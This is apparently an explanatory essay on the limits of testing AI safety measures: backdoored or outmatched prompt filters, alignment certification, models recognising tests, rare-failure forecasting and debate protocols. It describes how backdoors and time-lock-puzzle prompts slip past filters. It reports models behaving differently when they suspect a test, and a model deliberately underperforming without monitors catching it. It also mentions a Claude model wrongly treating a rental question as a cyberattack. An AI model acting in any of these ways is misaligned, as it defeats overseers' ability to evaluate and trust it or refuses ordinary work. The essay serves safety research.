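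The developer might still find this backdoor by reading the filter's weights, because the signature check is not designed to be hidden from someone who reads them. The white-box construction does hide the backdoor, but it relies on a layer of random weights that training leaves unchanged. Language models undergo long training that changes their weights, and in 2022 it was an open question whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive that.

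### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer who can't detect a backdoor might still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues considered several ways to do this. The developer could require proof that the supplier trained the model correctly, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training. The developer could train the model a little more, but this may achieve nothing, because a supplier can build a network that behaves the same as the original but that standard training steps don't change. The developer could also average the model's answers over small random changes to the input, which is called randomised smoothing. This works if the trigger changes the input by much less than the smoothing does, but a supplier who knows the amount of smoothing can design a trigger that makes a larger change.

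*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that in some settings a developer can remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The paper compares this to hand washing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The method develops an idea from the 1980s. Suppose a program does addition modulo n, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, but it gives wrong answers on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To add x and y, we pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results, which cancels out u. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so if we repeat the procedure with new values of u, the most common result is almost certainly x + y, even if we don't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

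An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses which input to corrupt, but in this method the defender queries the model only at random inputs, which the attacker can't target. Randomised smoothing lacks this advantage because its queries are all close to the original input, and an attacker can corrupt all the inputs in that region without noticeably affecting the model's overall accuracy.

The defender also has to know how to get the right answer for one input from the right answers for others, just as x + y can be computed from x + u and y − u. The proofs therefore assume that the correct labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The paper also shows that no method of this kind works for every distribution of data. The defender can check every assumption the paper makes about the suspect model.

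For a prompt filter, the developer would need a rule for working out whether a prompt is harmful from whether other, random prompts are. No such rule is known, so the developer in the running example can't yet use this method to remove a backdoor, even though an undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily permanent.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Even an honest filter can fail if it has much less computing time than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this for filters that read prompts before the model does. For every sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model, and a source of adversarial prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the adversarial prompts from the harmless ones. Any such filter that lets the harmless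 prompts through must therefore let the adversarial ones through too.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that the sender can lock quickly but that take everyone else a set amount of computing time to open, even with many computers at once. In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle and disguises it as an ordinary prompt. The model has time to open the puzzle, but the filter doesn't and can't detect that the prompt contains one.

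This theorem doesn't cover a filter with as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues argue that anyone with such a filter could train a new model instead of using the untrusted one. But a filter only has to classify prompts, and one with enough time to solve a puzzle can't necessarily do the model's other work. A developer might reasonably use a slow filter where the possible harm is severe.

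Two further theorems cover every polynomial-time filter, but they assume that the model holds a secret key that helps the attackers. Another theorem concerns output filters, which read the model's answers. Its measure of harm was constructed for the proof, and no efficient filter can evaluate it. The paper acknowledges that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. In the running example, if the judge can recognise harmful instructions in an answer, an output filter could too, unless the answer is disguised.

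Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, since it searches its prompts for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds inside. They reply that attackers have exploited contrived weaknesses before. In 2016 an attacker stole over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by using a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. The theft shows that such weaknesses can matter, but not how often they do, because nobody counts the ones that never mattered.

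They also conclude that developers can't achieve safety with filters outside the model, which is more than the theorem supports. The theorem shows that no fast prompt filter works for every possible model, but a developer needs a filter for only one. A red team can test whether that model acts on disguised requests that its filter misses, at least for the disguises the team can think of.

### Possible failures and actual ones

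Singh's bound applies to any system at its actual size, once the developer supplies values for H, v, p_clean and γ. The theorems about backdoors and weak filters are asymptotic. They prove that someone could build a model with a failure that no efficient test reveals, but they aren't evidence that anyone has done so with a given model, or that ordinary training would produce such a failure by accident.

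All three results show that a clean test is uninformative about the failures they describe. A red-team campaign succeeds exactly as often against an adversary that stays inactive as against a clean system, so a failed campaign provides zero bits of evidence by Kaur's measure. For an undetectable backdoor, the evidence is as close to zero bits as the hardness assumption allows at that size.

Suppose that before testing, the developer put the chance that an adversary was waiting for approval at 1 in 1,000. Testing should not change this estimate, whether the red team made 3,000 attempts or three billion. With the figures used earlier, the developer should expect this source to add about 0.19 failures per 1,000 uses, rather than 189. To lower the estimate, the developer would need to know who trained the filter, who can still change it or what it reads, and whether anyone checked the random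 numbers used in training.

### Certifying alignment over open-ended inputs

A broader impossibility claim comes from Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, a preprint on whether anyone can prove that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it behaves as intended, over an unlimited range of inputs. Agarwal argues that no verification procedure can have all three of the following properties, although any two are possible together:

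- it never certifies a misaligned system (soundness);
- it never rejects an aligned one (completeness);
- it runs in polynomial time (tractability).

Deciding exactly whether a neural network meets a specification is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time procedure can do it for all networks unless P = NP. For systems that can run any program, no procedure gives the right answer in every case, however long it takes. Agarwal notes that deployed language models aren't such systems in the strict sense, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. Only the hardness result applies to them, and it is an asymptotic statement about the worst case. Even if P ≠ NP, there may be a fast way to verify a developer's particular network, or one designed to be easy to verify.

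The rest of the argument is statistical. A fast procedure can try only finitely many inputs, and two systems may give the same outputs on all of them even though only one is aligned. Agarwal illustrates this with systems that output 1 for inputs above a threshold and 0 for the rest, where a system is aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. A tester who tries no inputs between 0.04 and 0.06 can't tell a system with threshold 0.04 from one with threshold 0.06. But a tester who knows the criterion can tell them apart with one test, by trying the input 0.05, for which the first system outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

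The general proof assumes that a pair of systems like this exists for every finite set of tests, which is plausible for language models. The next step is that the verifier must give both systems the same verdict, but this follows only if the verifier can use nothing except their outputs. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, and such a procedure could read the weights or, in the threshold example, the threshold.

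Testing a model from outside cannot certify its behaviour on every possible input, which already follows from the limits of a clean test result. The preprint doesn't show that any particular model is misaligned, and it acknowledges that certificates for bounded sets of inputs are possible.

### Models that recognise tests

A language model that behaved well only under test would usually have to work out from its input whether it was being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can do this. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, asked each model several questions about where each transcript came from, and used the answers to score the transcript. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random transcript of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition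 gives 1.

The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall. Several newer models have since been released. The scores depend on the method. Questions that work well for one model can work badly for another, and 11% of the variation in one experiment came from which model had written the real-use transcripts. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it.

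A score of 0.89 is far below the certainty that Singh's adversary has, but it could be enough for a model to pass testing and still misbehave in real use. Suppose the scores for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width. A model that mistook a test for real use only once in 10,000 times would then recognise about 2.4% of real uses. If it misbehaved only when it was that sure, it would have at least a 74% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests, and about 240,000 opportunities to misbehave in ten million real uses. A model that misbehaved when it was less sure would be more likely to fail a test.

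Some experiments indicate that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. A model showed more covert behaviour when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less when they introduced reasoning about being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a similar finding from Anthropic's system card for that model. Inhibiting the model's internal representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse once deployed than the tests suggest, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious once deployed.

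Evidence from robot control is weaker. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests how models handle hazardous tasks, models' visible reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes in which they controlled a simulated robot step by step. *SayDo* finds no systematic influence of this suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where the right response might be to refuse, then carried out the hazardous step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of the cases of suspicion, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Even if suspicion caused that whole difference, and the model suspected a test in a fifth of its episodes, its measured unsafe rate would be 36% instead of 39%.

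Counts like these can miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it. Researchers also use "evaluation awareness" to mean different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which studied 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

Developers now acknowledge the problem in their own reports. A September 2026 update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and says readers should also consider the findings on evaluation awareness. OpenAI also found that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught by monitors that read its written reasoning. The tests pushed the model to evade the monitors, so they don't show how often it would do so unprompted.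 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

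## Can results at several small sizes be extrapolated to larger ones?

Extrapolating requires an assumption about how the failure rate changes with size, because measurements at finitely many sizes are compatible with any behaviour at larger sizes. Suppose a developer builds a safety measure in versions of size n = 1, 2 and 4, and finds failure rates of about 20%, 10% and 5%. The rate could be 0.2/n, which is the obvious guess, or 0.2/n + 0.002, where the extra 0.2% comes from a blind spot that every version shares.

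| n | 0.2/n | 0.2/n + 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20.2% |
| 2 | 10% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 5% | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.22% |

In 3,000 attempts at n = 4, the two formulas predict 150 and 156 failures, but chance typically moves the count by about 12. At n = 1,000, the predicted failure rates differ by a factor of eleven.

The developer could fit a curve of the form a/n + b to the results and check whether b is zero. With 3,000 attempts at each of the three small sizes, the standard error of b is about 0.6 percentage points, three times the size of the blind spot. An 80% chance of detecting the blind spot would require about 150,000 attempts at each size. A single test of 3,000 attempts at n = 1,000 would do better, because the formulas predict 0.6 failures without the blind spot and 6.6 with it.

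Even perfect measurements at the small sizes wouldn't settle the matter. Consider the failure rate

0.2/n + 0.5 × [(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 4)]² / (n⁶ + 1).

The second term is zero at n = 1, 2 and 4, so this curve agrees with 0.2/n at every size tested. At n = 1,000 it gives a failure rate of 49%. We would reject this curve because we believe real failure rates follow simpler rules, but that belief doesn't come from the three measurements.

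### Rules for fitting curves

Computer scientists have the same problem when they time an algorithm on small inputs and want to know how its running time grows with input size. *How to Find Big-Oh in Your Data Set (and How Not To)* (McGeoch and Cohen, 1997) points out that no method of inferring such growth from data is guaranteed to be correct. *Using Finite Experiments to Study Asymptotic Performance* (McGeoch, Sanders and colleagues, 2002) therefore tests five rules of thumb, each correct for certain families of functions. One of them, the power rule, fits a straight line to the logarithm of running time plotted against the logarithm of input size, and takes the slope as the exponent.

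The draft chapter *Searching for Big-Oh in the Data* shows how the power rule can mislead on the function 3x^1.2 + 10,000. When the largest size tested is 128, the rule gives an exponent of 0.032, so the function looks almost constant. Doubling the largest size raises the estimate only to 0.053, because the growing term doesn't overtake the constant until x is about 860, well outside the range of the data. A variant of the rule that uses the differences between successive measurements removes the constant and finds 1.2 exactly, but an analyst would have to suspect a large constant to prefer it.

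When the data had almost no random noise and no large secondary terms, the automated rules usually came within a factor of about √x of the true growth. Noise made all of them worse. None could reliably tell a logarithm from a small power such as x^0.2, even when the researchers added logarithms to the list of candidate curves. One of the researchers tried to bound the same curves by hand, using a library of statistical tools but without knowing where the data came from. That researcher was wrong more often than any of the automated rules.

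McGeoch and colleagues had more success when theory suggested the shape of the curve. In one example, a program assigns jobs one at a time, each to the less busy of two processors picked at random. Their experiments suggested that the gap between the busiest processor's load and the average load hardly depends on the number of jobs, and other researchers later proved it.

They also recommend making claims that an experiment could refute. A single input could refute the claim that a sorting algorithm needs at most 3n log n comparisons at every n, but no finite experiment can refute the claim that the number of comparisons eventually grows no faster than n log n. A developer could similarly replace the claim that the failure rate is negligible with the claim that it is at most 0.2/n at every size, which a test at n = 1,000 could refute.

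### Key lengths and factoring records

Cryptographers extrapolate when they choose key lengths, and they take the shape of the curve from theory. An RSA key is secure only if nobody can factor a large number N into its two prime factors. The fastest known method for ordinary computers is the number field sieve, whose running time grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

Factoring records can be compared with this formula. In 2019 a team factored RSA-240, a 795-bit number, using about 900 core-years of computing (one core-year is one processor core running for a year). In 2020 factoring RSA-250, an 829-bit number, took about 2,700 core-years on comparable hardware. That is three times as much work, and the formula predicts 2.7 times as much.

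Factoring a 1,024-bit number would take about 200 times as much work as the 829-bit record, or 540,000 core-years, according to the formula. A large organisation could supply that much computing, which helps explain why standards bodies have retired 1,024-bit keys. A 2,048-bit number would take about 200 billion times as much work as the record. The formula leaves out a correction that shrinks slowly as N grows, so the 2,048-bit figure could be off by a sizeable factor, but there would still be a wide safety margin.

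All of this assumes that attackers will use the number field sieve. Its predecessor, the quadratic sieve, has a running time of roughly exp(√(ln N × ln ln N)). Extrapolating from 829 to 2,048 bits with that formula multiplies the running time by about 7 × 10¹⁷, which is about three million times the increase for an attacker using the number field sieve. A sufficiently large quantum computer would make both formulas irrelevant, because Shor's algorithm factors integers in polynomial time.

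### The break of SIKE

SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to resist quantum computers. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the underlying scheme in 2011, and a team submitted SIKE to NIST in 2017. The best attack then known was a search that required exponentially more computation as the key size increased. In 2021 Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto used an optimised version of that search to solve a deliberately small instance that Microsoft had published as a challenge. The search took just under ten core-years. In July 2022 NIST kept SIKE as a candidate for another round of study.

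Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published a different kind of attack. In SIKE, each party publishes some extra points on an elliptic curve so that the other can finish the calculation. Castryck and Decru recovered the secret from these points, using a theorem about products of elliptic curves that Ernst Kani had proved in 1997. Their program solved the small challenge in about four minutes on a single core. It broke the smallest version intended for real use, which was supposed to be as hard to break as AES-128, in about an hour, and the largest in less than a day. Later work turned the idea into a general polynomial-time attack, so longer keys would not have made the scheme secure.

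The 2021 result accurately measured how much computation the search required. Larger experiments with the same search would have estimated the exponential trend more precisely, but would not have shown that the new attack was possible. A trend in the computation required by known attacks predicts security only if nobody finds a better attack. The main evidence that nobody will is how long capable people have looked without finding one. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for failure-free running, eleven years without a successful attack would have given SIKE a 92% chance of surviving a twelfth.

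Attacks on AI safety measures have a much shorter history and rarely have a running-time formula like the number field sieve's. Extrapolating from AISI's two timings for biological jailbreaks, ten minutes and then over seven hours, would suggest that they will soon take months of work, but this assumes no one discovers a faster technique.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

For a model that is already built, the number of prompts people send is often the quantity that grows after testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a few hundred prompts to predict how bad the worst response to many thousands will be, even if none of the tested prompts produced a failure.

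The researchers measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it shows the harmful behaviour. A prompt that the model nearly always refuses might still produce that behaviour once in 100,000 responses. Most of the risk in use comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Extreme value theory, with some further assumptions, suggests that the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability follows a power law in the number of prompts. The researchers fit this law to the ten highest values in the test set and extrapolate it to larger numbers of prompts.

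For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the power law each further tenfold increase shrinks it by a third of its current value. The best of 10,000 prompts should then work about 0.2% of the time, the best of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the best of a million about 6.5%.

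In the main experiment, a model generated 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers computed how likely four Anthropic models were to give one specific harmful answer, or a keyword within it. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared them with the results for up to 90,000 others. For the chance of any harmful output, they drew prompts repeatedly, which let them compare against up to 500,000. Their method fits a line to the ten highest transformed probabilities, while the baseline fits a bell curve to all of them. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means wrong by a factor of ten.

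| Forecast | Power law on the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. It did better at extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000, with 86% of the misuse forecasts within a factor of ten.

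In a smaller, more realistic test, Jones and colleagues also sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for the keyword. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, and were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed one half. In a third experiment, they used 100,000 system prompts to give a model various jobs and personalities, and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points on questions where no tested system prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not.

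These forecasts extend over at most three orders of magnitude, and they assume that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. The attackers in the study don't adapt. The running example goes from 3,000 attempts to ten million, which is 3.5 orders of magnitude and slightly further than anyone has checked. If the filter always blocks the same prompts, every blocked prompt has an elicitation probability of exactly zero, and there is nothing to fit. The developer would then have to use another continuous measure, such as the filter's internal score, and find out whether it follows a similar law.

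### Probabilities too small to sample

A different approach is to calculate a rare failure's probability directly. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) presents a benchmark for this, using three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random inputs. Each method had to estimate how often a given word-piece would be the model's top prediction for what comes next, when the true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few to see most of these events. Wu and Hilton found the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs.

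Importance sampling tests inputs where failures are most common, then corrects for having oversampled them. Suppose that one prompt in a million is in Welsh, and that a filter fails on half of the Welsh prompts and no others. A random sample of 65,536 prompts has a 94% chance of containing no Welsh. Someone who tests only Welsh prompts would find that the filter fails on about half of them, and could multiply that by one in a million to get the correct overall failure rate of one in two million. Wu and Hilton's versions automatically search for inputs likely to cause failures by calculating which changes to an input make the target output more likely. Any red-teaming method can be used for the search if testers can work out how common the inputs it finds would be in an ordinary sample.

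But the search can fail, in which case the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit hash, but treating the output as random gives that hash an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

An alternative to searching for rare outputs uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The method splits each activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 real activations this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to include some that produce very rare outputs. The accuracy of the resulting probability estimate depends on how close the two parts are to being independent.

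Importance sampling performed best in these tests, and both approaches beat random sampling. But the better of the two importance-sampling methods on one-layer models was the worse one on four-layer models, so results on this benchmark are weak evidence about which method would work on a commercial model.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a problem with the original ranking: it was based on estimates adjusted using the true probabilities, which are unknown in a real application. The adjustment was made partly to deal with estimates of zero. Without it, the search-based methods often returned zero for the rarest events. The method that recombines activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

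Their own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before. The program keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target output, makes slightly varied copies of them, and repeats this with a stricter threshold. On the same small models, its estimates were less biased than those from recombination but more scattered, with some severe underestimates. It did better or about as well when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but the recombination method did better when underestimates were penalized much more, as they would be in an audit for catastrophic failures, because it tends to overestimate.

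Other successors from 2026 take on harder events or avoid sampling. Parulekar and Liu describe a method by Angell and colleagues that estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. It alters the model's activations to make harmful answers common, then reweights those answers to match the unaltered model. Wu and colleagues estimate probabilities without samples, but so far only for networks with random weights. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from AISI, still lists estimating rare probabilities, with or without sampling, as an open problem, and mentions a hunch that methods without sampling may scale further.

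Even a perfect estimate would depend on the chosen distribution of inputs. Wu and Hilton used inputs whose tokens were drawn independently, which is far from how attackers write.

### More computing time per answer

Researchers can also vary how much computing a model uses to reason before answering. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI researchers did this while attacking two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which had no special training against the attacks. For several of the attacks, they also varied the attacker's resources, such as the length of the prompt.

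In many cases, the share of attacks that succeeded fell towards zero as the models used more computing power. This was clearest on tasks with one correct answer, such as arithmetic problems where the attacker tried to make the model give a different number.

Extra computing didn't have the same effect on requests for harmful information. The researchers say this is because an attacker can phrase such a request so that it's unclear whether an answer would break the rules, and longer reasoning doesn't resolve that ambiguity. They also found that an attacker can target the model's reasoning, either by getting it to think less or by drawing it into long, unproductive thought that uses a lot of computing without making the model safer.

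So computing time behaves somewhat like a security parameter for some tasks and not for others. Even where the measured curve approaches zero, it could level off at a small positive rate, as in the example at the start of this section. The researchers also chose the attacks, so a new attack might have a different curve.

### Past human level

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that some trends in AI behaviour may break when models go from human level to well beyond it. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he expects a "phase shift" at that point and that none of today's data comes from beyond it. Developers currently train models on tasks where people can judge the results fairly well. Once people can't, training may reward answers that merely look good.

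Irving compares this to the game of Go. A program that trains only against one weak opponent learns to beat that opponent but loses badly to a strong one. He also recalls Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022 that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After its developers also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

Irving says that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, already held the opposite view when they worked together at OpenAI around 2018. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew. Irving acknowledges that decades of machine learning have taught the AI companies that experiments work, and that the companies may be right. More capable models may also generalise better, so the Sparrow example may be weak evidence about current ones. Irving accepts this possibility but doesn't think anyone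 should rely on it. He mentions a recent Claude model that treated a question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack.

The case for extrapolating a smooth trend is strongest when the same mechanism operates at every size. The number field sieve runs the same steps on an 829-bit number as on a 795-bit one, and a model doesn't change when more people use it. In Irving's argument, however, people's ability to check the work does change, so even a smooth curve might be misleading. Suppose a model's true failure rate stays at 1% as it becomes more capable, but the share of failures its judges can recognise falls from 90% to 10%. The measured rate then falls from 0.9% to 0.1%, so the model appears to be getting safer.

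Irving himself extrapolates when he predicts superintelligence within two or three years, largely from the recent pace of progress. This is consistent with his argument, because he thinks companies can keep collecting data that makes models more capable, but that human supervision doesn't improve at the same rate. His argument gives a reason to expect a break in the trend, but it doesn't show that one will happen or that it would be abrupt.

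Researchers can recreate the situation at a small scale, for instance by giving a model a much weaker judge and observing how the model behaves as the gap widens. Irving's new organisation, Resolution, plans experiments to expose such obstacles early. It also plans to study mathematical models of systems more capable than their supervisors, which can be done before any such system is built.

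## What do asymptotic guarantees for debate training leave to experiment?

In debate training, two copies of a model argue about a question, a judge with less computing power picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. The theorems about debate describe what happens when both sides argue as well as they can. Only experiments can show whether trained models argue nearly that well, and whether judges are as reliable as the theorems assume.

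### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. A judge who can't check a long argument may still be able to check one small part of it, if the debaters find the part that matters. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a trillion-step computation. Alice writes down what the computer's memory held halfway through, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this with the half Bob picks each time, and after 40 rounds a single step remains, which the judge can check by hand.

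If Alice's result is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, but Bob may have to run the whole computation to find out which. The 2018 analysis allowed for this by assuming that the debaters had unlimited computing power. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a polynomial-time judge can answer any question in the class NEXP with the help of such debaters, if they play optimally and can cross-examine each other. This class contains questions for which a "yes" answer has a proof that may take exponentially long to check.

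### Obfuscated arguments

Debates between people showed what can go wrong when debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano ran debate experiments with contractors (*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, 2020), and later that year Barnes described a problem that such debates had revealed, called an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater can break a claim into subclaims so that one of them is false, but neither side can work out which.

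Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem of obfuscated arguments with an example from Barnes. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, are given the product of two large random primes. A fast test shows both of them that the number isn't prime, but Alice claims that it is. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would have to find a factor, and RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to do that. If he picks an interval at random, Alice will probably be right about it, and he will lose the debate.

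The contractors' debates showed that using the 2018 theorem in practice requires a further premise, that a debater who knows an argument is wrong can also find the mistake. This premise can fail for real debaters. The debates didn't refute the theorem, because a debater with unlimited computing power would factor the number.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024; first circulated in 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater can win with a polynomial number of computing steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. The protocols also work for AI systems that make random choices. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. A model defending a large piece of software would have to document every part of it in advance, whereas in the 2018 version the debaters work out only the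 part in dispute.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted to keep the efficiency of the 2018 version without requiring Bob to find the mistake. In their protocol, Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim in question is true. Each round then has four steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into q subclaims.
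2. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. A trusted random draw from Bob's probabilities settles whether each subclaim counts as true, and so whether the main claim does. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
4. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round.

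In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

Suppose Alice offers 12 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can say that each has an 11/12 chance of being true. If Alice picks a subclaim and bets that this probability is too low, she gains 1/12 in 11 cases out of 12 and loses 11/12 in the other, so on average she gains nothing. Bob therefore only needs to be as uncertain as Alice is, which he can do without finding the mistake.

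A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against an honest argument. If all 12 subclaims are true and the conclusion needs all of them, he can claim that exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. His probability for each subclaim is then off by only 1/12, but the conclusion seems certain to be false. The theorem therefore requires stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most δ of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρδ of being wrong. An argument that needs all 12 subclaims has ρ = 12.

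Arguments from many pieces of evidence are more stable. Suppose eight of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of the studies find this. Reversing two of the eight at random always removes the majority, although each of the eight has only a 1/4 chance of being reversed. No other way of choosing which studies to reverse has a larger effect for the same chance per study, so ρ is 4.

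If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this errs on the side of safety, because stability is needed only to let honest arguments win. Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, so they suggest that debaters could write proofs in a form that a computer can check and use the protocol for other claims.

### The main theorem

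The main theorem has two halves. Let d be the depth of the debate and n the length of the question. First, suppose that Alice has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it correctly. Then she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, even one with unlimited computing power. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

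(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that can be made as small as we like by giving Bob more computing power. He needs a circuit of at most about q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η² gates, and each gate may run Alice's model once. The 2^(3q) arises because Bob has to handle all 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims, so the number of subclaims per round must stay small.

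A second theorem combines these halves. Suppose Alice commits to a strategy and Bob gives the best response to it. If neither can gain more than ε/ρ^(d+1) by changing strategy, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. Alice's answers to the subclaims and the stability condition may each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions.

These conditions are demanding at a fixed size. Suppose a debate has six levels and each claim rests on 12 subclaims with ρ = 4, as in the drug example, so that ρ^(d+1) is 16,384. With ε at 1%, the theorem guarantees that Alice is right more than 95% of the time only if each condition fails on at most one question in 1.6 million. The formula for Bob's circuit gives about 8 × 10²⁵ gates for each bit of the question, times an unspecified constant. That is an upper limit, so a trained model might do well with far less, but the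 theorem doesn't show that it would.

The new protocol makes training signals less rare. In the older version of debate, with 12 subclaims and six levels, if Bob picks subclaims at random, he finds a single hidden mistake about once in three million debates. In the new protocol, the number of debates needed for a useful signal grows as ρ^d, which is 4,096 in this example.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that developers can tell whether training has succeeded from Alice's average payoff. This holds only if Bob plays near his best, because a weak Bob lets a dishonest Alice score well too. The difference in payoff can also be hard to measure. In the example, answering 5% of questions wrongly lowers the limit on Alice's payoff by only about three in a million. If payoffs typically vary by 0.1 from debate to debate, developers would need at least a billion debates to detect that.

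### A good opponent that training has to find

The theorem proves that a suitable Bob exists, but the proof gives no practical way to build him. It starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever some test that Alice could run distinguishes his probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them to defeat that test. The number of adjustments needed before no such test remains is at most roughly proportional to 2^q, so the final Bob is a fairly small circuit.

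Every adjustment requires the true answers, which take exponential time to compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that this procedure "cannot be run". Finding Bob takes exponential time, but running him takes only a moderate multiple of Alice's computing time if q and η are fixed. Training has to find him without the true answers, and there is no proof that it will.

The July 2026 version of the paper reports that the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error.

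### The four claims of the safety case

Buhl and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched how a developer could use a theorem like this in a safety case. Their example is a model that does AI research inside an AI company. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset. The developer wants to show that it won't sabotage the research. The argument needs four claims, and each depends on several kinds of evidence.

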